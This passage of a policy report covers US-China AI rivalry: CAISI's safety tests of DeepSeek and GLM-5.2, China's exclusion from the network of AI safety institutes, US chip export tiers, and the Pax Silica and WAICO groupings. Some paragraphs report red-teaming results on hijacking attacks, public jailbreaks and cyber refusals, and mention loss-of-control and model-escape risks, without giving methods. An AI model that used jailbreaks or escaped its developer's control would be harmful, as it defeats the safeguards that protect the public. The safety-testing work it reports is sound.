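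These results would be useful to anyone running DeepSeek's models, including people in China, but the American government presented them as a victory. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The announcement also compared prices and reported how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives. President Trump's AI plan had assigned CAISI to study both adversaries' AI systems and the state of international competition. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the 94 percent figure was meant to warn about safety or to promote American AI.

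The tests look more credible in light of CAISI's later work, which included some favorable results. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2 in 2026, and the model refused most malicious cyber requests even when the testers used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, because their wording did not make the purpose obviously malicious.

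CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from downloaded weights, without any filters Z.ai may use in its service, but tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on. CAISI acknowledged that testing Z.ai's service might give different results. The same could be true of the DeepSeek figure, so part of the gap may come from how companies distribute their models. The comparison is still fair for a safety test, because a criminal can download the weights too.

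Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government appears to have answered the 2025 tests directly. A year later, when American agencies accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports but told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). By then, Chinese experts had separately reached some of the same conclusions as CAISI. In the month of the DeepSeek tests, China's most influential AI standards body published a new framework on AI risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the framework showed growing concern about loss of control and about the abuse of open-source models, the kind CAISI tested.

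### What exclusion protects and what it costs

The best reason to keep China out of the network is the risk of leaks, especially from tests involving biological weapons. Canada's safety institute argues for as much openness as possible about testing, but would still withhold biological and cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks. American companies gave CAISI versions of their models with some safeguards turned off, and would probably be less willing to do so if a Chinese institute belonged to the network. One of CnAISDA's members, a research centre under the industry ministry, provides testing services to China's military industry.

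Trust is a problem even for less sensitive work. CnAISDA's relationship with the Chinese government is unclear, so a foreign institute could not be sure that CnAISDA's promises would bind anyone. But these arguments apply only to part of what the network does. Guidance on keeping logs and choosing benchmarks reveals no secrets, and the members made theirs public. They could have discussed it with Chinese researchers first and kept the weapons-related tests among themselves.

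The network took 20 months to produce its first guidance document, which weakens the argument that a small group of like-minded governments can move faster, though including China might well have slowed it further. The closed group was also just as vulnerable as the summits to the US government changing its mind.

The strongest argument for including China is that the best open-weight models are Chinese, and without a Chinese partner, British and American testers may get access to them no earlier than the public does. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results on 23 July. Because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, they could run only some of their usual tests, and they had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. If they had found something alarming, they would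 have had four days to persuade Moonshot to hold back the weights. Chinese membership in the network would not have guaranteed earlier access, since CnAISDA has no evident power over Chinese companies, but it would at least have given the testers a contact in China.

A shared way of measuring models might also reduce disagreements over who is ahead. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek put its V4 model about three to six months behind the best models. CAISI estimated eight months. The difference matters for Amodei's plan to slow down within the lead. Joint testing could show how much of it comes from the choice of tests, though both sides would still have reasons to prefer their own numbers.

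It is hard to name a specific project that failed because the network left China out. Individual members have had some contact with Chinese organisations. The British institute has approached several, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The United States has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names, and admitting China to the network would not lift those restrictions.

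Safety practices have spread to China even though it is outside the network of safety institutes. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, later signed a domestic version of that pledge. Singer and colleagues conclude that ideas about safety can spread between countries without a formal international institution, as long as they suit each country's interests.

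That works for ideas, which can take a year or two to spread, but warnings are more urgent. The network's founders wanted to monitor AI accidents, and CnAISDA's launch document called for early-warning thresholds for systems that might cause a catastrophe. If an emergency involved both American and Chinese servers, the institutes best able to recognise it would have no common procedure for reporting it and would have to rely on personal contacts or talks between their governments.

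## The US chip tiers of 2025 and the spread of Chinese AI

The network of safety institutes left China out without ranking other countries, but in January 2025 the United States issued a rule that sorted every country by how many advanced AI chips it could buy. Critics of blocs expect such treatment to push non-aligned states towards Chinese technology. The chip tiers can't be the main reason Chinese AI models have spread widely since then, because the US government dropped the tiers two days before companies had to comply, and the models' users include American companies, which were not excluded.

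### Who could buy how much

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was one of the Biden administration's last acts. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended mainly on the buyer's country. In practice, this created three tiers of countries.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced American chips |
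|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unlimited, if buyers promised not to pass the chips on |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Malaysia, Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | A cap for each country until the end of 2027 |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and others under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

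The cap for a tier 2 country was a total amount of computing power. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calculates that it equalled 49,901 Nvidia H100 chips, which would have cost about $1.25 billion. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about half as many chips, which were also less powerful. But the allowance had to cover a whole country for three years, while the leading companies were planning much larger clusters.

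Buyers had several ways to get more chips. A Polish university could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, which would not count towards Poland's national cap. The Polish government could double that cap by giving Washington security assurances. A Polish company that met strict security standards could apply to become a "validated end user" and install up to about 320,000 H100s by 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security set that limit to keep such companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models.

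American cloud companies that wanted blanket permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one tier 2 country. CSIS expected these limits to cause trouble for Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia.

The framework limited where people could train and store frontier models much more than who could use them. A company in Jakarta could still use American models over the internet, and the rule exempted open-weight models. The bureau also defended the limits on safety grounds, arguing that if the largest clusters and most advanced models spread gradually, there would be time to understand the risks of each generation and develop safeguards.

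That is a more direct safety argument than most people make for AI blocs, but the exemption for open-weight models weakened it, since chip limits don't affect downloads. The exemption could even have made things worse, because it gave tier 2 developers a reason to publish their weights, after which nobody could enforce the safeguards. CSIS pointed out that if these developers trained an advanced model on American-controlled chips, its weights would come under US export controls unless they published them.

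### Complaints from the middle tier

Polish officials were upset that their country, a NATO member, was in the same tier as Yemen. President Andrzej Duda said the United States had not counted Poland among its most trusted friends, according to Small Wars Journal. The Polish embassy asked Washington to explain the decision, as PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* reported. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Greece and Portugal were also missing from tier 1. CSIS thinks the Americans wanted partners with export controls strict enough to stop chips from leaking to China, and that not all loyal allies had them.

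The cap would not have affected Poland much at first. CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning* (2025) quotes the deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, who said Poland would use less than 10 percent of its limit that year. He was more worried about the long term, because American decisions seemed arbitrary and made planning difficult. Notes from Poland (2025) quotes the computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, who drew the harsher conclusion that tier 2 countries should forget about developing their own superintelligence.

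India had more immediate plans for the chips. In April 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the predominant view in India as a worry that the rule would stop American companies from building AI infrastructure and developing models there, two things both governments had said they wanted. An executive at an American chip company expected India to exceed its cap soon, though chip companies had reason to want the caps gone.

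CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most. Its data centres had a capacity of 100 megawatts in 2023 and were on course for about 3,500 by 2027, nearly half of which would suit Nvidia's most advanced chips. The Chinese company ByteDance, which owns TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts. Leases like this one made American officials suspicious of Malaysia's data-centre boom.

Several people predicted that middle-tier countries would turn to China. Polish industry experts warned of this in Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025). The Secretariat's *Behind New US AI Diffusion Rules* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the situation to 5G, the mobile network technology that Chinese companies had sold around the world a decade earlier. Microsoft sells cloud computing in many of the countries the rule capped, so Smith had a commercial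 interest in the matter. CSIS expected a milder outcome, with middle-tier countries trying to build an adequate AI industry of their own and relying less on Washington.

According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework. Companies would not have had to comply until 15 May, so nobody found out who was right. The law firm O'Melveny reports that one reason the government gave was that the rule had hampered American diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe, so the government accepted at least part of the critics' argument.

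The caps therefore never stopped a sale, so they did not cause later purchases of Chinese AI. The announcement could still have had an effect, because it showed more than a hundred governments that Washington was willing to ration their access to US chips. But the clearest later move by a government that had complained was toward the United States, when India joined Pax Silica in February 2026.

### From caps to deals

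On the day the administration dropped the caps on American chip exports, it also warned other countries against buying Huawei's Ascend AI chips. It said that using them anywhere in the world probably violated American export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology it had no right to use.

The administration then tried to make American technology the default choice. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI exports programme, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete AI stack of chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications. Anthropic wants tight controls on China, and it also wants democracies to supply the technology that the rest of the world runs on. The two aims are compatible as long as the buyers don't pass the technology to China, which was also the concern behind the tiers.

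The Gulf states got the most generous terms. The United States and the UAE signed an AI agreement in May 2025, and on 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department allowed the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), the UAE had promised to prevent diversion and to match its domestic investments in AI infrastructure with investments in the United States. The announcement also mentioned the UAE's military partnership with the United States.

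The best counter-example to the critics' claim is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that had used Huawei equipment and had close ties to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company the following April. The threat of losing American technology led G42 to move away from China, as defenders of a coalition would predict.

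G42 had unusual advantages, though. It had rich backers, it was choosing between the best chips in the world and an inferior substitute, and it received an investment from Microsoft in return for giving up Chinese equipment. A company in Ghana or Bolivia that did the same could not count on such an investment.

The deals were also less predictable than the rule they replaced. Despite its faults, the Diffusion Framework set out in writing how much a tier 2 government could buy and what it could do to get more. Within 18 months the UAE went from having its chip purchases capped to being able to buy chips without a licence, partly because of a military partnership and investments that most countries could not offer. Even China could buy some advanced chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began case-by-case reviews of applications to sell it Nvidia's H200, a more powerful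 version of the H100.

Dropping the framework also caused confusion about an older rule. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries in other countries. Quartz (2026) reported concerns that, after the administration stopped enforcing the framework, Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy high-end Nvidia chips without licences. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences, but did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using chips they already had. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that the "enforcement pause" was narrower than some companies may have assumed.

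### Cut off at short notice

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, which gave other countries a better reason than the tiers had to worry about relying on American AI. The Diffusion Framework had not restricted online access to American models, so this was a new kind of restriction, and users had no time to prepare. *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (García-Herrero, 2026) mentions only a brief cut-off by a leading American developer. But a hospital that had built its records system on one of these models would have learned that a US official could have the model switched off overnight.

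The other was the rule of 16 November on chips in foreign data centres, which also restricted chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, not including Poland or India. The Commerce Department wrote in the rule that the five countries had a "higher-than-normal risk" of letting chips reach unauthorised buyers (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Overseas data centres that served companies from China, Russia and several other countries also had to identify their users. The department issued the rule without first asking for public comment and gave companies with sales under way 90 days to get the new licences (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

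Singapore answered that it was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies using it to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Malaysia told its data centres to comply with the US chip rules. It had a lot to protect, since the industry had attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021 (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*).

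On 1 December the Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament he was prepared to accept an American condition that chips made by US companies in Malaysia go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He would not agree to stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Malaysia had "no other choice", he said, if it wanted to advance its chip and electronics industries. By 6 December he had asked two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the impact, which could affect tens of thousands of jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

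Malaysia is a better test of the critics' argument than Poland or India, because the new restriction applies to it. So far it has kept its ties with both sides. Three weeks is too short to judge, but Anwar's answer suggests that a government with a large American investment to protect will bargain before switching to China.

### Why few countries can switch to Chinese chips

A country that loses access to Nvidia's chips has nowhere else to buy the same amount of computing power. Anthropic, which lobbies for export controls, cites an analysis in which Huawei's output falls from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027. If Huawei sold a quarter of its 2026 output abroad, those exports would equal about 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year.

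Huawei would also struggle to spare that quarter. Chinese AI companies say a shortage of chips is one of the main things holding them back, and every Ascend chip sent to Kuala Lumpur leaves one fewer for them. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that even Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

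American pressure adds to the difficulty. In May 2025, days after Washington warned about Huawei's Ascend chips, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a national AI project would use them. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day. Malaysia's data centres have helped Chinese AI much more by renting American chips to Chinese companies.

For now, the critics' claim is weak for chips. A government that Washington refuses has more to gain by negotiating with Washington than by turning to Huawei. This could change if Huawei's production grew quickly, since a country that had resented American licences for two years would readily buy its chips. The Diffusion Framework might have had very different results if Huawei had made half as many chips as Nvidia.

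### Why Chinese models spread anyway

Models are much easier to switch, and García-Herrero points out that people around the world already run DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. It is harder to tell why they choose these models.

Download counts do not show why users choose a Chinese model over an American one. Suppose a health ministry in Jakarta uses Kimi where it might have used Claude. It may have chosen Kimi to save money, in which case it would switch if Anthropic matched Kimi's price. It may have been unable to buy Claude at all. Or it may worry that Washington could cut off its access to Claude, in which case it would keep running Kimi on its own servers even if the prices were the same.

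American companies help separate these causes because they can buy any model they like. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the Republican chairs of two House committees described in a report of 20 November 2026 how US companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, had adopted Chinese open-weight models. The companies found the models cheap, good enough for the work and easy to adapt. If these advantages are enough for a company in San Francisco, they would probably be enough for one in São Paulo even if Washington had never restricted chips.

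Nearly complete exclusion from American AI does seem to help Chinese AI spread. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek's share of AI use outside China was highest in countries such as Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where American services are restricted or unavailable. But those restrictions come mostly from sanctions and companies' own decisions about where to operate, and have little to do with AI blocs. DeepSeek, whose chatbot is free, was also unusually popular in much of Africa, where most people could use American models but might not be able to pay for them.

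These figures measure different things, and none is a very good measure. Microsoft estimated the use of one Chinese service, and it sells competing products. Download counts include people who try a model once and delete it, while a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of employees adds only one to the count. Anthropic says businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than the leading closed ones, which is plausible, but Anthropic makes closed models.

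The evidence that buyers fear being cut off is the weakest, partly because a careful buyer has little reason to announce it. The June order gave them grounds for that fear, and Standerski was worried about arbitrary American decisions when Poland was using less than a tenth of its chip allowance. To measure the fear, researchers would have to find customers who accepted a weaker or more expensive model so they could run it themselves. An open-weight model from any country would meet that need, so fear of Washington helps Chinese developers mainly because they make the best open-weight models. The House chairmen recommended building up American open models, which would give these customers another option.

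Chip controls may also have spread Chinese models by encouraging companies to publish their weights. A company that can't get enough chips to serve millions of foreign customers from its own data centres can still publish the weights and let the customers supply the chips. Chinese companies have other reasons to publish, such as winning attention from developers, so it is hard to say how much the shortage contributes. Anthropic noted in May that Chinese companies seemed to be starting to keep their best models to themselves, despite the controls.

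Cheap models would therefore have spread even without an American bloc, though exclusion and distrust probably added some users. But using a Chinese model does not commit a government to siding with China. A ministry that runs Kimi in its hospitals needs to know how Kimi performs in safety tests, so it has a reason to want Moonshot to work with the American and British testers.

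## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Joining an AI grouping led by Beijing or Washington is a more public choice than downloading a model. Two such groupings now exist. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, and in July 2026 China and 28 other countries signed a treaty creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed WAICO almost five months before Pax Silica began, so the proposal was not a response to Pax Silica's launch. Even so, the order in which the two were established resembles what critics of blocs predict, which is that China will respond to an exclusive US club by forming its own.

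### What Pax Silica's members agreed to

*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) lists seven signatories: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They signed in Washington on 12 December 2025 to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers for everything AI needs, from minerals and electricity to chips and frontier models. They had reason to worry, because China had used its near-monopoly on some critical minerals against the United States during their tariff war.

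NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the declaration, in which the signatories said they would try to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology. They also wanted to coordinate how they enforce their own rules for keeping sensitive technology away from "countries or entities of concern", but did not name China.

Pax Silica is an AI bloc because it shares with partners while restricting outsiders, but it is a loose one. The declaration is not binding, and Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* notes that it introduced no new chip policies. The United States had already spent years building export controls, mining agreements and chip alliances with many of the same countries, and the controls on China would remain without Pax Silica.

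Pax Silica also differs from the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates became the eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute, and Kazakhstan joined in June 2026. None of them is a liberal democracy. Amodei would ask members to reject AI-powered repression, but the declaration contains no such request. It also offers China nothing in return for accepting limits on AI. We can therefore learn something from Pax Silica about how blocs affect rivalry, but very little about whether a coalition that made China a serious offer could get a deal.

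Pax Silica offers its members little so far. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, they will receive "concierge" help with buying American AI, but their own companies appear unable to join the groups that sell it abroad under the American export programme. The State Department has advertised grants of between $1 million and $50 million for a system to verify the origin of chips, AI equipment and minerals and speed them through customs, beginning with a trial in Panama. If the system works, its records might eventually help members notice where chips went missing.

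### Why the membership counts differ

Published counts of Pax Silica signatories range from seven to 35, mainly because they refer to different documents. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the original declaration had 25 signatories, while 35 countries had signed the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate text from a summit in Washington that June.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 signatories to the declaration after the June summit, where Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama joined. The 25th signatory in ITIF's count may have signed later in the summer, or ITIF may have included Taiwan, which endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic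 initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new members, the number the State Department announced on the summit's first day. The department's list the next day had ten, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

| Document | Date | Signatories | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 24 after the June summit, 25 by August | Not binding |
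| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35, including the United States | Not binding |
| WAICO agreement | July 2026 | 29 at first, 38 by mid-August | Treaty |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Not binding |

The AI Opportunity Statement requires even less of governments than the declaration does. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support "pro-growth" regulation, joint research on energy and chips, and investment in data centres. They also plan to look for ways to export their AI stack together. At least ten countries signed the statement without joining Pax Silica.

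### A letter telling countries to choose

On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter's central line: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." American officials wrote that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was a commitment and "not merely a membership subscription". News reports said there were 35 recipients, but the United States is one of the 35 signatories, so at most 34 other governments could have received the letter.

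Kazakhstan became the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. The move alarmed an American official, who told Reuters that partners "can't have it both ways", according to bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026).

It is unclear whether the State Department ever sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when it would go out or whether the wording would change first. The department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". So the draft shows what some American officials wanted in August, but not that Pax Silica has a rule against belonging to both groups.

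The draft letter fits badly with how the State Department introduced Pax Silica eight months earlier. The Tribune quoted the department calling it a "positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others". So far, Pax Silica does not seem to share many secrets, and WAICO does not seem to give China a way to obtain them, so the risk of members passing on sensitive technology would be a weak justification for the letter. Washington values Kazakhstan mostly for its minerals, and could lose access to them by issuing an ultimatum.

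### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten members of Pax Silica went further on 15 November 2026 and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the seven founders, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed on a common framework for deciding which technologies and infrastructure need protection. Sensitive technologies include software, materials and know-how that a hostile state could steal to gain a military advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power networks and communications systems.

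The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of each country's own protections and proposed five working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation
- adoption of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs
- security and resilience

This is more specific than anything in the 2025 declaration, but it created no treaty obligations, tariffs or trade bans, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. Any restrictions will depend on what the governments decide later.

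Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the following week, according to the South Korean report *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026). On 24 November, the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily still reported ten signatories in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Ten is therefore the firm number, though the three European countries may have signed since.

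Singapore's experience suggests that signing Pax Silica gives a country little protection. One day after Singapore signed as an "aligned partner", the US Commerce Department issued the rule that requires licences for advanced chips going there. A government deciding whether to give up WAICO for Pax Silica might reasonably ask what it would get in return. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in July among AI policy experts, several of whom had the same question. The experts said that, after the US government's order took Fable 5 offline, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

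### An organisation that any country can join

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

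SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists eight more countries that joined soon afterwards: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. They brought the total to 37. *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a total of 38 by 19 August, and the figures probably differ only because another country had joined by then.

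As a treaty organisation, WAICO has a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica, but its powers seem modest. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC's outline of the agreement includes no power to inspect laboratories, test models or punish members. When SESEC wrote, the organisation was still settling its leadership.

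WAICO's three priorities are to help developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work on AI. The matching would benefit Chinese companies, since most members have limited AI industries.

The experts in Tanner and colleagues' account called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said it had few African participants, which seems inconsistent with SESEC's list, where ten of the 29 founders are African. Their criticism about commitments was reasonable, though. They noted that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy, and countries can download those models without joining any organization.

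### Both governments promise sovereignty

WAICO is based on what China calls "digital sovereignty". In a position paper submitted to a UN meeting in July 2026, the Chinese government argued that countries have the right to "independently choose their paths" in developing digital technology. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles launched in October 2023, had already asked states to respect other countries' sovereignty when supplying them with AI. President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not "a solo performance by a single country".

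American officials use language similar to China's. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, they promoted "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative to global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). They meant that countries should buy American technology and use it on their own terms. China is also seeking customers, but it wants to pursue AI sovereignty through the UN and a new organisation, whereas the Trump administration distrusts international bodies.

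Helberg said in June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) traces this view to the July 2025 AI plan, in which the administration complained that international efforts had produced burdensome rules and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. If American officials believe that China uses such bodies to spread its own rules, they will see WAICO as confirmation, however open its membership is.

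Neither idea of sovereignty helps with verification. If inspectors wanted to check whether a laboratory in Shanghai or Texas was training a model above an agreed limit, the government could refuse them by citing its right to choose its own path or its rejection of global governance. Sovereign governments do agree to inspections when they want to, as they did in the INF Treaty, but neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has prepared for them.

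### Did the American bloc provoke the Chinese one?

The proposal for WAICO came before Pax Silica, so Pax Silica cannot have caused it. SESEC traces the organisation to the 2023 initiative and sees it as the product of years of work on an alternative to existing rules. China also has a World Data Organization in Beijing. Creating two such bodies looks more like a general policy of hosting international organisations than a reaction to a single American decision.

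The United States had restricted chip exports to China since 2022, before any of these steps, so the controls could still be part of the cause. Xi's complaint about solo performances fits that explanation. But a government that wanted influence over AI rules and customers for its models would have had good reasons to found WAICO even with unrestricted access to chips. To show that the controls mattered, a researcher would need some record that Chinese officials created the organisation because of them. General speeches against monopoly are weak evidence of that.

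None of WAICO's founders is known to have asked to join Pax Silica and been refused, which counts against a more modest version of the critics' claim, that Pax Silica drove countries into WAICO once both were available. Russia, Belarus and Cuba were never likely candidates for a US-led group. The Commerce Department's November rule restricts chip sales to Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, but all three had signed the WAICO agreement four months earlier, so resentment of the rule cannot explain why they joined, though it could keep them in.

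In the best-documented reaction, American officials drafted the August letter because Kazakhstan had decided to join WAICO as well as Pax Silica. China's foreign ministry replied that each country has the right to choose its partners, as ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) reported. China could easily say this, since WAICO loses nothing when its members also join Pax Silica. The reply made the United States look like the country dividing the world into camps, even though China had founded WAICO a month earlier.

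This resembles a security dilemma more than simple provocation. American officials see a supply chain that China can cut off, and organise their partners to protect it. Chinese officials see a group that, in the words of TechCentral, "hopes to starve China of resources" in the AI race, and they court the countries outside it. When a country turns out to belong to both groups, Washington tightens its terms. So far the steps are small compared with the missiles of 1983. One was a letter that the State Department may never have sent, and the San Francisco Declaration did not stop Trump and Xi from planning to meet in Shenzhen.

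### What the groups do about catastrophic risk

Neither Pax Silica's founding declaration nor the AI Opportunity Statement mentions biological weapons, loss of control or testing for dangerous capabilities. The statement's signatories say they want "secure and trusted" AI, but the actions they list are about growth. The omission was deliberate, at least on the American side. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi, Kratsios (2026) recalled with approval that Vice President Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

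The San Francisco Declaration comes closer, because its signatories want to stop hostile states from stealing AI technology, and theft can be a safety problem. If thieves copied a frontier model from a data centre in Abu Dhabi, they could remove its safeguards and use it to plan attacks anywhere. Better security at the data centre would prevent that, but it would not address the risks from a model whose developer releases the weights or one that escapes its developer's control. The working group on security and resilience has not yet shown whether it will take up either problem.

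WAICO's founders want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). SESEC adds that the organisation intends to reduce risks while closing the gap between rich and poor countries. But none of WAICO's three priorities is a safety programme, and it has not announced any model tests or a system for reporting accidents.

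Governments' priorities may be part of the explanation. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. An organisation trying to recruit 38 governments would naturally emphasise skills and infrastructure, while one trying to recruit suppliers would emphasise investment.

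Both countries do more about these risks outside the two groups. In June, President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to frontier models before release. Chinese rules on AI now cover misuse, malfunction and wider risks to society. At a separate UN summit in Geneva in July, which American companies also attend, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. That proposal is closer to useful safety cooperation than anything WAICO has announced.

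The American administration dislikes international bodies, but Helberg said officials were also discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. They had not decided. The conversations were with allies, so China was not an obvious candidate. Still, a government that accepts the case for coordinating against "real-world harms" is closer to exchanging warnings with a rival.

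Neither group was doing much safety work to begin with, so it is hard to blame either for ending it. The greater danger is that the demand to choose sides spreads to bodies that do this work. Kenya is a founding member of WAICO and also belongs to the network of safety institutes, where it helps write guidance on testing models, so it is well placed to tell each side what the other is doing. A rule that forced it to choose one would remove a useful contact between them.

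### Rival members but not yet rival standards

Neither group seems to have issued a technical standard. Pax Silica's members want "trusted" cables, data centres and networks that countries of concern do not control. This would exclude some Chinese suppliers but would not require equipment to work differently. SESEC considers it unclear whether WAICO's members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice.

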